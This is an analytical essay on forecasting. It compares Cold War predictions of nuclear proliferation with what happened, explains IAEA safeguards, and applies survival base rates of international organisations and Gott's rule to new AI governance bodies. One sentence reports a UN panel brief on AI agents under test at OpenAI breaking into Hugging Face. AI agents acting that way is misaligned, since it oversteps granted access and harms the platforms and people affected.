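For most of the Cold War, officials and independent experts expected nuclear weapons to spread to many more countries than they did. Four countries had them at the start of 1963. Nine have them in 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed it. To limit the spread, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. It promotes civil nuclear power and checks that countries do not use it to make weapons. In 1968 governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear plants.

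Officials discussed a treaty of this kind for years before it existed, and the most accurate forecast of the period did not depend on it. Both facts count against the explanation that the forecasts were bad because nobody could have foreseen this institution. If that explanation were right, forecasters would have a strong reason to distrust any base rate that predates a new agency or treaty.

### Kennedy's warning

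On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy said he feared that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers.

Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, a Brookings Institution history of nuclear forecasts, describes this as a prediction of 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but Kennedy was giving totals, and he attached a condition. The figures were still far too high. There were six nuclear powers in 1970, counting Israel, which had an operational weapon by May 1967 according to the historian Avner Cohen, and seven in 1975, counting India, which had exploded a device in 1974 but took many more years to turn it into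 a usable weapon.

Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces the warning to a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had sent Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He expected many others to follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five.

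The memorandum also contained a table showing how long each country would need to test a weapon and how much it wanted one. Among the new countries that could test within about six years, McNamara rated China's motivation as high, Israel's as moderate to high, and West Germany's as moderate. He rated the others as low, very low or unclear, though he thought that India's and Japan's depended on China. Counting only the motivated countries would have given a forecast of two or three new nuclear powers by 1973. There were two, China and Israel, so the table behind Kennedy's warning was much more accurate than the warning itself.

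### What the intelligence agencies expected

National Intelligence Estimates present the joint view of American intelligence agencies. The latest general estimate when Kennedy spoke was *Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities of Free World Countries* (1961). According to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), it distinguished France and Israel, which had decided to build weapons, from a larger number of countries that could build them but had not decided to.

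Three months after the warning, the agencies issued another National Intelligence Estimate, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). They judged that eight more countries had the means to build nuclear weapons within ten years, but that only China had started and that Israel would probably try. They did not expect "widespread proliferation". They thought China might test a device in early 1964, but more likely in late 1964 or after. China tested one that October. The agencies wrongly expected the device to use plutonium, but they correctly identified the two countries that would build nuclear weapons within the decade.

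Yusuf mistakenly writes that this estimate repeated McNamara's forecast. The estimate listed eight countries *able* to build weapons, and its fuller text has Canada and Italy in place of McNamara's Australia and South Africa. Lavoy, using a copy with the names removed, had presumed that the two lists were the same.

The next estimate, *Prospects for a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Over the Next Decade* (1964), came out days after the Chinese test. It gave India a better than even chance of deciding to develop nuclear weapons within a few years, but still expected no widespread proliferation. *The Likelihood of Further Nuclear Proliferation* (1966) again judged India likely to start a weapons programme soon. India did test a device, but not until 1974.

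The table lists these forecasts with others that Yusuf and the National Security Archive describe. The National Planning Association was an American research group, and Leonard Beaton was a British writer on defence.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1957 | Intelligence agencies | Up to ten more countries able to build; a growing number would do so within ten years | Three did: France, China and Israel |
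| 1960 | National Planning Association | 12 countries able to build within five years | Two did: France and China |
| February 1963 | McNamara | Eight new powers possible by 1973 | Two |
| March 1963 | Kennedy | Ten in all by 1970, 15 or 20 by 1975 | Six, then seven |
| June 1963 | Intelligence agencies | China, and probably Israel, within ten years | Both |
| October 1964 | Intelligence agencies | India likely to decide within a few years | Tested in 1974 |
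| 1966 | Beaton | As many as 32 in all by 1995 | Eight |
| December 1975 | CIA | Ten more countries with the potential and the incentive | Two: Pakistan and South Africa |

Forecasters sometimes underestimated how soon a country would get the bomb. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most probable date. But Yusuf found that after China's test, pessimists greatly outnumbered everyone else, and no forecaster questioned the assumption that the weapons would keep spreading. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and officials shared a "proliferation paradigm" that shaped how they saw both the past and the future. If so, their agreement was weak evidence because their forecasts were not independent, just as a hundred runs of one language model are not independent.

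### Counting the countries that could

Yusuf found that only the National Planning Association, among these forecasters, stated a basis for its projections, so one has to infer the others' reference classes from what they wrote.

Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, came closest to stating a reference class. He wrote in March 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation" to build atomic weapons once it could. His class was countries able to build the bomb, and his base rate was four out of four. By Laplace's rule of succession, that gives the next capable country a 5 in 6 chance of building one. At that rate, nearly seven of the eight countries on the 1963 list would have built the bomb, but only three did.

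Healey's reference class had two faults. First, it left out countries that had considered building a bomb and declined, because they were harder to identify than countries that had tested one. Canada, for example, had nearly everything it needed by the late 1950s and chose not to build one. Second, the four countries that had built the bomb were the main victors of the Second World War and all had permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council, so their record was much weaker evidence about countries like Sweden or Italy than about great powers.

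Other forecasters relied on the trend in technical capacity. Reactors, uranium and trained engineers were becoming more common and could be counted. The National Planning Association used measures of industry and technology to sort countries into three groups, which contain 26 countries in Yusuf's summary. Of these, only France, China, India and South Africa ever built a bomb. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea also built one but were not in any of the groups, so technical capacity was a poor guide even to which countries to watch.

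Earlier arms-control pacts would also have made a pessimistic reference class. Germany evaded the limits on its forces after the First World War, and the naval treaties of the 1920s collapsed in the 1930s. Nuclear forecasters seldom used this class explicitly. The nearest example in Yusuf's survey is a 1946 State Department report, which argued that rivalry between states would defeat any system of international policing. In June 1957, weeks before the IAEA was founded, the intelligence agencies also thought it almost certain that effective control would become harder.

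A forecaster who wants to estimate how many countries will build nuclear weapons has to multiply the number that could by the share that will decide to. Many forecasters left out this second step, in effect assuming that every capable country would build them. They also overlooked that a country has less reason to build a bomb now if it could do so within two years of deciding to. The 1963 analysts saw this, and thought Sweden and India were acquiring the ability to build a bomb without actually building one.

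The mistake is easy to repeat. Yusuf's table of past errors lists a 1963 projection that India would test in 1967 or 1968. Those dates match a passage in the June 1963 National Intelligence Estimate about how soon India *could* produce a device if it chose to, but the analysts thought it probably would not.

A forecaster could have ignored which countries were able to build nuclear weapons and counted only those that had built them. Three countries joined the United States in the almost eighteen years between its first test and Kennedy's warning, or one every six years. Extending that rate gives five nuclear powers in 1970 and six in 1975, both within one of the true figure. But it gives about 15 by 2026, and only ten countries have ever built the weapons, including South Africa, which dismantled its six. The spread was never as fast as Kennedy feared, and it later slowed further.

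### Did forecasters overlook the treaty?

Officials were working on a non-proliferation agreement before Kennedy gave his warning. Ireland had been proposing resolutions on the subject at the United Nations since 1958. In November 1962, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked the White House for permission to approach the Soviet Union about an agreement (*Agreement on Non-Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons*, 1962). In July 1965, the State Department's intelligence chief, Thomas Hughes, assessed which countries would accept a draft sponsored by both countries (*Attitudes of Selected Countries on Accession to a US-Soviet Co-sponsored Draft Agreement*, 1965).

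The 1963 analysts also predicted that China would almost certainly refuse to sign such an agreement and that France and Israel probably would too, but that it would discourage other countries from starting nuclear weapons programs, including some that stayed outside it. China and France did not join the NPT until 1992, and Israel never has. The analysts were less accurate about the Soviet Union. They thought its wish to stop the spread was too weak to change its policy much, but five years later it co-sponsored the treaty with the United States.

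The dates also count against the idea that an unforeseen institution made the forecasts wrong. The NPT came into force in March 1970, when the number of nuclear powers was already four below Kennedy's figure. The IAEA existed throughout the 1960s, but it inspected only particular plants and materials, and many countries had no obligation to let its inspectors in. In 1965 a presidential panel still thought the agency needed broader responsibilities, a larger budget and better technical staff.

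Forecasts did not improve once the treaty existed. India's nuclear test in 1974 alarmed the CIA, which listed ten potential nuclear powers the next year and saw "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation". Of the ten, only Pakistan and South Africa went on to build weapons. The CIA's analysts knew all about the treaty but underestimated either its effect or the other reasons countries had for not building weapons.

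The treaty is a more plausible explanation for the later slowdown. Before it came into force, a new country built the bomb about every five years. In the 56 years since, only four have (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), or one every 14 years. India and Pakistan never joined, South Africa joined after dismantling its weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. This pattern could mean that the treaty worked, or that countries that didn't want the bomb signed and those that did stayed out.

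### How safeguards work

The IAEA's checks are called safeguards, but in 1963 the intelligence agencies used the word to mean a supplier's right to inspect what it had sold. They pointed out that one Indian reactor was under safeguards only because it used heavy water from the United States. Once India replaced that water with its own, it could use the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. The device India exploded in 1974 contained plutonium from that reactor.

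Under the NPT, safeguards cover all nuclear material in member countries without nuclear weapons, whoever supplied it. Each country declares its material and the plants that hold it. Each plant keeps accounts in which opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal closing stock. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

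The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, as enough for one bomb. If a plant handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, material accounting could miss the loss of a bomb's worth because the amount falls within the measurement error. Accounting also can't detect material that a country never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a large secret weapons programme. The agency later gained wider rights to information and access in countries that agreed to them. When it finds a violation, it can report the country to the Security Council, but it cannot force the country to comply.

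The agency's founding, survival and performance are again separate questions. Governments founded it, and it has lasted 69 years. Its performance is harder to judge, because its inspectors spend most of their time in countries that may never have wanted a bomb. The inspectors also look for a scarce material that they can weigh, and both superpowers wanted them to find it. A different agency, such as one for AI, might lack these advantages.

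### Other reasons countries held back

The eight countries on the June 1963 list allow a small test of the rival explanations. The United States had promised to defend Canada, Italy, Japan and West Germany, and none of them built a bomb. It had no such treaty with China, India, Israel or Sweden, and all but Sweden built one. If alliances made no difference, there would be about a 7% chance that all three builders were among the four countries without a treaty. This suggests that alliances mattered, but the list leaves out Britain and France, which built the bomb despite being American allies, and Switzerland, which was neutral like Sweden and did not build one.

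Cost only partly explains why so few countries built nuclear weapons. The agencies estimated in 1963 that a country with the necessary industry could explode its first device for $140–180 million and then make one or two bombs a year for $20–30 million. Many countries could afford that, and Pakistan and North Korea later built bombs while poor. A force that could threaten the Soviet Union would cost far more. The agencies expected France's to take 40% to 60% of its defence budget by the late 1960s, and thought most European governments would see no point in a token force. Cost was therefore a stronger reason for restraint in West Germany than in a country whose enemy was a weak neighbour.

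In several capable countries, domestic politics discouraged building a bomb. Every Canadian party opposed a national weapon, Japanese voters were deeply hostile to one, and Sweden's government kept putting off a decision while its military secretly did research. The agencies thought India would not start a programme under its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. He died in 1964, and India waited another ten years before testing, so his personal opposition cannot have been the only restraint.

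Pressure from the superpowers is easiest to see in Eastern Europe. In McNamara's table, the entries for East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland read "USSR prohibits". The United States had less control over its friends. It pressed Israel for years but failed to stop its weapons programme. In the 1970s it persuaded South Korea to give up a secret weapons programme, begun when the South Koreans doubted that American troops would stay. South Korea's case supports both pressure and protection as explanations, since the United States could threaten to withdraw the protection that made a bomb unnecessary.

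*Toward a More Proliferated World* (2020), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, credits treaties, American security commitments and tough penalties together with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. That is probably right, but the same countries tended to have all three, and the ten countries that built weapons and the few dozen that abstained are too few to separate the effects. In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (November 1964), the State Department official Walt Rostow advised studying the factors that mattered in each capital and acting directly on them. This inside view was a better way to predict a government's decision than counting reactors.

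### Warnings that help defeat themselves

Kennedy issued his warning so that people would prevent what it described. If a warning leads governments to act and the danger passes, the forecast looks wrong, although it may have been right about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an official thinks there is a 70% chance of 15 nuclear powers by 1975 if governments do nothing and a 20% chance if they agree on a treaty. Once they agree on one, the 20% forecast can be scored but the 70% forecast can never be tested.

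After China's test, President Lyndon Johnson set up the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation under the former defence official Roswell Gilpatric. In January 1965 the committee warned that if India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and that it would then be unrealistic to expect Germany to hold back. Without energetic action, it wrote, the number of countries with weapons programmes would grow faster and faster, "possibly beginning within a matter of months". It recommended a treaty, assurances to India and Japan, economic penalties and a stronger IAEA. The United States later pursued much of this, and Lavoy credits Johnson's policy with slowing the spread considerably.

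This defence could excuse any false alarm, so it needs checking against what happened. To his credit, Kennedy stated his condition in advance. But he was discussing a test ban with inspections, and the treaty governments agreed that August banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Countries could still test underground, and China and France refused to sign. If a ban with inspections was needed to prevent 15 or 20 nuclear powers, that many should have appeared. The committee's warning has a similar problem, since no rush began in the three and a half years before the NPT opened for signature.

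Policies that followed the warnings may have helped stop Sweden and South Korea, which had both worked towards a bomb. But Yusuf found that most of the countries on the lists never started a weapons programme. Some might have started if their neighbours had, but there is little reason to think a warning stopped them.

A warning can also make the outcome it predicts more likely. The 1963 analysts thought Sweden's government would face more pressure to decide whether to build a bomb if nuclear weapons seemed to be spreading and disarmament talks were failing. Publicly predicting that 20 countries would soon have nuclear weapons could have strengthened the Swedes who wanted their country to have them.

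### Later forecasts

By 1985 American intelligence had become less worried. Lavoy quotes an official reassessment that found the incentives to build a bomb "have not been as strong as once thought" and also credited the growing strength of the non-proliferation system. Pessimism returned after 2003, when investigators exposed a black market in nuclear technology run from Pakistan. In 2004 a United Nations panel warned of a coming "cascade of proliferation". Since then, only North Korea has joined the nuclear powers.

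Yusuf made his own forecast in January 2009. He reasoned that experts had overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons for sixty years, and concluded that the nuclear world of 2020 could resemble that of 2009. There were nine nuclear powers in both years. His reference class was earlier predictions on the same subject, much like the class of predictions Hanson had proposed to Yudkowsky in 2005. It worked better than counting the countries capable of building nuclear weapons had.

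Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 prompted new warnings about proliferation. Brookings' *Will Putin's Invasion Spur Nuclear Proliferation* cited Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium and America's worsening relations with Russia and China. The worsening relations are more worrying, because cooperation between the superpowers is among the better explanations for the treaty's success. An article on the history site HNN argued that the risk of a new wave was lower than many believed. It quoted Brookings scholars Michael O'Hanlon and Bruce Riedel, who had written that Kennedy's prediction might prove "premature, not wrong". But Kennedy had named 1970 and 1975, and if those dates are dropped, no evidence could ever show his prediction to be wrong.

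## International AI bodies: survival statistics and borrowed models

The IAEA has lasted 69 years, which is one reason people propose it as the model for an international AI agency. But forecasters don't have to rely on one example, because political scientists have compiled records of more than 500 international organisations, including those that failed. These records give a base rate from a much larger class than anyone had for the euro. But the best-known new AI body falls outside that class, and people can reasonably disagree about which part of the class the other new AI bodies belong in.

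### The bodies that exist in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a resolution of 26 August 2025 (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025), which governments adopted by consensus (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The vote was 117 to 2 (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*), with only the United States and Paraguay voting no (Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*, 2026).

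The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can only publish an annual report and shorter briefs on non-military AI, and it may not prescribe policy. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review their findings, according to the panel's release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The release accompanied the panel's first brief, on an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel had released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first of a series of UN meetings on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

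China has sponsored a more conventional body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its Council makes the decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

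National AI safety institutes cooperate through a looser network, which nine countries and the European Union launched in San Francisco in November 2024 based on a joint mission statement. The institutes test AI models together and compare methods, but no treaty binds them. Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the network later replaced the word in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

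The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would seek it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

| Body | Founding act | Legal form | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Expert panel within the UN | Publishes assessments |
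| WAICO | Agreement signed by 29 countries, July 2026 | Intergovernmental organisation | Promotes cooperation; its Council decides how |
| Institute network | Mission statement, November 2024 | Informal network | Joint testing and research |
| Manchester Compact | None yet | Undecided | None yet |

### Turning 39% into a yearly risk

An *intergovernmental organisation* (IGO) is a body founded by agreement among at least three states, with a permanent secretariat, meetings and a budget. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 IGOs created between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) had ended by 2015. Member states replaced 61 with a successor, dissolved 58 and merged 40 into other organisations. Another 48 lapsed into inactivity, which the dataset counts as death after ten years.

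It would be a mistake to give a new organisation a 39% chance of ending soon. Some of the 561 had been at risk for ten years and others for nearly two centuries, and the 39% lumps them all together. What a forecaster needs is the yearly hazard rate. If that rate is h and stays constant, the chance of lasting n years is

(1 − h)ⁿ

An organisation with a 1% yearly risk of ceasing to exist has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, and one with a 2% risk has an 82% chance. Over 49 years, a 1% yearly risk would end 39% of organisations, so that alarming total is compatible with a small yearly risk.

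Of the 218 deaths in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset, 47 came within ten years of founding. All 561 organisations had at least ten years in which to fail, so the ten-year death rate is 8.4%, or about 0.9% a year. The death rate was higher in the second decade, when about 64 more organisations died, at least 12% of those that had survived the first. Founders' enthusiasm may sustain organisations in their early years, or governments may be slow to give up on them.

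The risk has also varied a great deal from decade to decade. The yearly rates in this table are calculated from the share of existing organisations that ended in each decade.

| Decade | Share that ended | Approximate hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 29% | 3.4% |
| 1970s | 12% | 1.3% |
| 1980s | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1990s | 18% | 1.9% |
| 2000s | 8% | 0.8% |

The Second World War and the end of the Cold War account for the worst of these decades. Using 0.9% for the next ten years therefore assumes that they will be about as peaceful as an average decade since 1815, weighted towards the period after 1945, when most of the organisations were founded. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also suspects that competition has become a more common cause of death as organisations with similar jobs have multiplied, and AI already has several such organisations.

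The count also depends on what counts as a death. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, started from another version of the same records, which treats most mergers and replacements as survival and has 140 deaths among 534 organisations, or 26%. Excluding mergers and successors from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's deaths lowers her figure from 39% to about 21%. The lower figures are more relevant to a government that wants the work to continue, while 39% is more relevant to an employee of the organisation or someone betting on whether it will exist under its present name.

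### Members, staff and zombies

Over the whole period, 28% of organisations with worldwide membership ended, compared with 41% of regional ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model shows a much larger difference, with European organisations seven times as likely to end as global ones at any given time. That figure is somewhat doubtful because the model holds the number of members and the rules for joining fixed, although global organisations are nearly always large and open. The model probably can't separate the effects of these features. It also gives organisations with restricted membership a lower hazard rate than open ones, the reverse of what she finds by comparing the two groups directly.

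Organisations with more members also had a lower risk of death, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni acknowledges that this may be partly because successful organisations attract members. Her later article, *What Kills International Organisations*, found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause of death, and that organisations were more likely to succumb to them if they were new, had few members or dealt with issues that create winners and losers. WAICO is new and has few members (29), and it will have the third weakness too if it tries to decide who gets access to advanced AI.

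Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, thought that staff mattered most to an organisation's survival. In their sample of 150 organisations, the size of the secretariat was the only significant predictor of death. In their later count, only 6 of the 126 organisations with at least fifty staff had died. A larger staff may help because officials can look for new tasks when the old ones run out, and they have a strong incentive to do so. But governments also give more staff to organisations they intend to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra do not claim to have ruled out this explanation. Flexible treaties made no detectable difference to survival. *Who gets to live forever*, CORDIS's summary of their wider research project, calls this result surprising.

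By this measure the UN panel looks fragile. Its 40 experts have other jobs, and it borrows its secretariat from UN offices. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative help because they distrusted UN agencies that compete for mandates and money. That protects the panel's independence but leaves it without officials whose careers depend on its survival.

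Survival is a weak measure of success. Dijkstra and Debre cite the political scientist Julia Gray's finding that only half of international economic organisations are functioning. The rest are dead or "zombies", which continue to operate but make no progress towards their goals. The half already excludes dead organisations, so a forecaster should not multiply it by a survival rate. Specialists can also disagree about an organisation's status. Gray describes the Arab Maghreb Union as a revival, saying it stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre list it as dead, saying it has not met since 2007.

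### Technical body or security body?

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, technical and scientific organisations had a hazard rate about 40% below that of economic ones. Security organisations had a rate about 30% above it, though that difference could be due to chance. If an economic organisation has a hazard rate of 1% a year, a technical body would have a 94% chance of lasting ten years and a security body an 88% chance. Classifying an AI body as technical rather than security therefore changes its forecast survival over a quiet decade by only six percentage points.

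The choice between security and technical bodies as a model matters much more for forecasting whether an organisation that ends will be replaced, and whether it will survive a crisis. When Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted only organisations that ended without a successor or a merger, security bodies were nearly four times as likely as technical ones to end this way. Of the 47 organisations that existed just before the First World War, 16 had gone by 1929, including both security organisations but only 2 of the 19 technical ones. The telegraph and postal unions, founded in 1865 and 1874, still operate today.

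An AI body can go in either group. The UN panel reviews research, cannot tell anyone what to do and must stay out of military matters, so it sounds technical. Yet its first brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". Both descriptions are accurate, so the forecaster has to ask why technical organisations last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues that they last because they deal with subjects of little political interest and clear practical benefit. AI is no longer a subject of little political interest. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), 128 delegations raised AI in the September 2026 debate, up from five delegations four years earlier, and more raised it than raised climate change.

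A railway organisation may be a better guide than the postal union. In 1882 European governments founded a conference to standardise their rolling stock so that trains could cross borders. Its work was technical, but it mattered militarily because armies moved by rail. After 1914 France and Germany fought for control of the conference. It survived the war on paper and gained members, but was practically deadlocked until it dissolved in 1938. A forecaster who had classed it as technical would have been right about its survival to 1918 but wrong about nearly everything else. AI's military importance makes it more like railways than the postal service, so an AI body should get only part of the technical discount.

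### The bodies missing from the data

WAICO belongs in the dataset's class, or will once its agreement is in force, but the UN panel does not because it is what scholars call an *emanation*, an organisation created by another organisation instead of directly by states. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left emanations out because states join them almost automatically and may abandon them just as easily. An earlier study that included them found that they died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992. The panel is also unusual for an emanation because its members are people, not governments. The 0.9% rate is therefore probably too low for it, but the data cannot show by how much.

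In 1955 the General Assembly created a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which still reports to it 71 years later. Its purpose is very close to the present panel's, since both bring experts together to assess the risks of a new technology, although the committee's members are states that appoint scientists. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended the panel, lasted about a year because it was meant to finish once it had reported. Temporary bodies like this must account for some of the high death rate among emanations, but they are irrelevant to a panel that is supposed to report every year.

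The Global Partnership on AI, an earlier body set up outside the UN, is a less encouraging comparison. It grew out of a 2018 proposal by Canada and France for an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. It started in 2020 with 15 members and lasted only four years as a separate body before merging in 2024 into the AI work of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

Three cases are too few to establish a base rate, and another author could find three with a different record. But these cases show that the forecast depends on whether governments regard the panel as a standing part of the UN, like the radiation committee, or as one stage in a longer argument about who should govern AI.

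### Borrowing the climate panel

Proposals for international AI bodies lean heavily on famous precedents. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews the proposals and sorts them into seven models according to what the institution would do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual example for building scientific consensus, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for enforcing restrictions, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for joint research. The list is useful for seeing what people want from an institution, but it is seriously flawed as a set of reference classes because people copy institutions they have heard of, and those are mostly the ones that lasted. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes the same complaint about her own field, where scholars explained the robustness of organisations by studying a handful of long-lived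 ones.

If an international AI body follows the IPCC's pattern, it will last a long time and have a slow, indirect influence. Two UN organisations founded the IPCC in 1988, so it too is an emanation. Its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the 1992 climate convention. Governments have accepted its reports as a common basis for negotiation ever since, though they have let global emissions rise for most of that time.

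Oweke identifies several differences between the IPCC and the AI panel. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each round of reports, while the AI panel must produce a report every year. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. The AI panel has no body of member states above it, and its founding resolution did not specify how it should set its rules of procedure. Developing countries wanted a modest channel for government influence, but rich countries fiercely opposed any. Four of the panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies, so independence from industry may be harder to secure than independence from governments.

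Each of these differences makes the AI panel quicker and freer to say unwelcome things, but they also remove what may have kept the IPCC alive. Governments that have argued over a summary line by line find it hard to disown the result. Climate science had an independent expert group before the IPCC, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which three scientific and UN organisations set up in the mid-1980s. It faded away within a few years, once governments had their own panel in the IPCC. The AI panel's independence makes it more like the Advisory Group than the IPCC, so anyone who forecasts from the IPCC's 38 years is using the wrong precedent.

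### Borrowing the IAEA and CERN

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect systems and test them against safety standards. The IAEA's survival is an encouraging precedent, but nuclear oversight developed slowly. An American plan for international control of atomic energy collapsed in the late 1940s. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and it opened in 1957, but full inspections came only with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

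The comparison fails because inspectors can weigh plutonium but would struggle to count trained AI models, which anyone can copy in minutes. Computer chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, because training the largest models takes many of them and few companies can make them. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors might use records kept on the chips to check what a data centre had trained. This method would make an agency more feasible, but it gets weaker as people learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

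Politics is a bigger obstacle. Both superpowers supported the IAEA, but in 2026 the United States voted against appointing a panel that can only write reports. A forecaster should therefore be far more doubtful that governments will found an inspecting agency than that it would last once founded, and the IAEA's long life is evidence only about its survival.

A forecaster who uses CERN as the model would instead expect a laboratory with its own buildings, a large staff and contributions fixed by treaty. Such bodies are hard to close, and CERN has run since 1954. But its purpose was unusually easy for countries to share. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, and no company was competing to discover the same particles. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, considered a joint AI safety project along these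 lines. They thought it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed, and that the companies might refuse to give it access to their best models.

The European Launcher Development Organisation, which dates from the same generation as CERN, is a relevant comparison for a "CERN for AI" that would build powerful models and not only study them. It set out in the 1960s to build a rocket, a technology with obvious commercial and military value. Its members quarrelled over costs and over who would make which stage, and its Europa rocket never put a satellite into orbit. In 1975 it merged with a sister organisation to form the European Space Agency, which did much better. A joint AI laboratory would probably find the engineering easier, but the quarrels over money and national advantage seem very likely to recur.

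### Gott's rule

All these forecasts require a choice of reference class. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, a method that appears to avoid it. Suppose you come across something at a random moment in its life. You are then as likely to be in the first tenth of its life as in the last tenth, or in any other. If its age is a, the chance that it will last at least another t years is

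a / (a + t)

If we observe something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 of its age and 39 times its age. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that it had an even chance of lasting between about 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit.

The UN panel is about 466 days old, counting from the founding resolution. Under Gott's rule, it has a 95% chance of lasting between 12 more days and 50 more years. Its chance of surviving another decade is 11% under the same rule, compared with roughly 90% based on the IGO data. For the IAEA, which is 69 years old, Gott's rule gives an 87% chance of surviving another decade.

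Gott's rule does badly with young intergovernmental organisations (IGOs). It gives a one-year-old organisation a 10% chance of reaching its tenth birthday, but 92% of all the IGOs in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's dataset reached theirs. The rule fails here because the moment isn't random: people ask how long the UN panel will last because governments have just created it. Gott warned against applying the method at a special moment, such as to a marriage during the wedding.

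The physicist Carlton Caves made a more general objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2000). He argued that the rule makes sense only for someone who knows nothing about how long such things usually last, and we nearly always know something. Caves listed some dogs, picked the six that were more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott that none of them would live to twice its age. The rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, but Gott did not take the bet.

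Gott's rule still has some merit for old institutions. It implies that the hazard rate falls with age, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that the risk did fall after about thirty years. But she had to count organisations to learn this. Gott's rule still relies on a reference class, because it groups the panel with walls, dogs and everything else that has a beginning and an end.

### What a forecaster could ask

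There seem to be no public forecasting questions on whether the UN panel, WAICO or the institute network will last. The panel would be the easiest to write one about, because its members' terms end in February 2029. Someone could ask whether the General Assembly will have appointed a second set of members by the end of that year.

This date is also why a constant hazard rate suits the panel poorly. Governments are unlikely to abolish it mid-term when they can just fail to renew it. If terms stay at three years, the panel faces three renewals in the next ten years, in 2029, 2032 and 2035. A 95% chance of renewal each time gives an 86% chance of surviving all three, and a 90% chance gives 73%. An estimate in that range seems reasonable. It is a little below the rate for ordinary IGOs, as expected for an emanation, and far above Gott's 11%.

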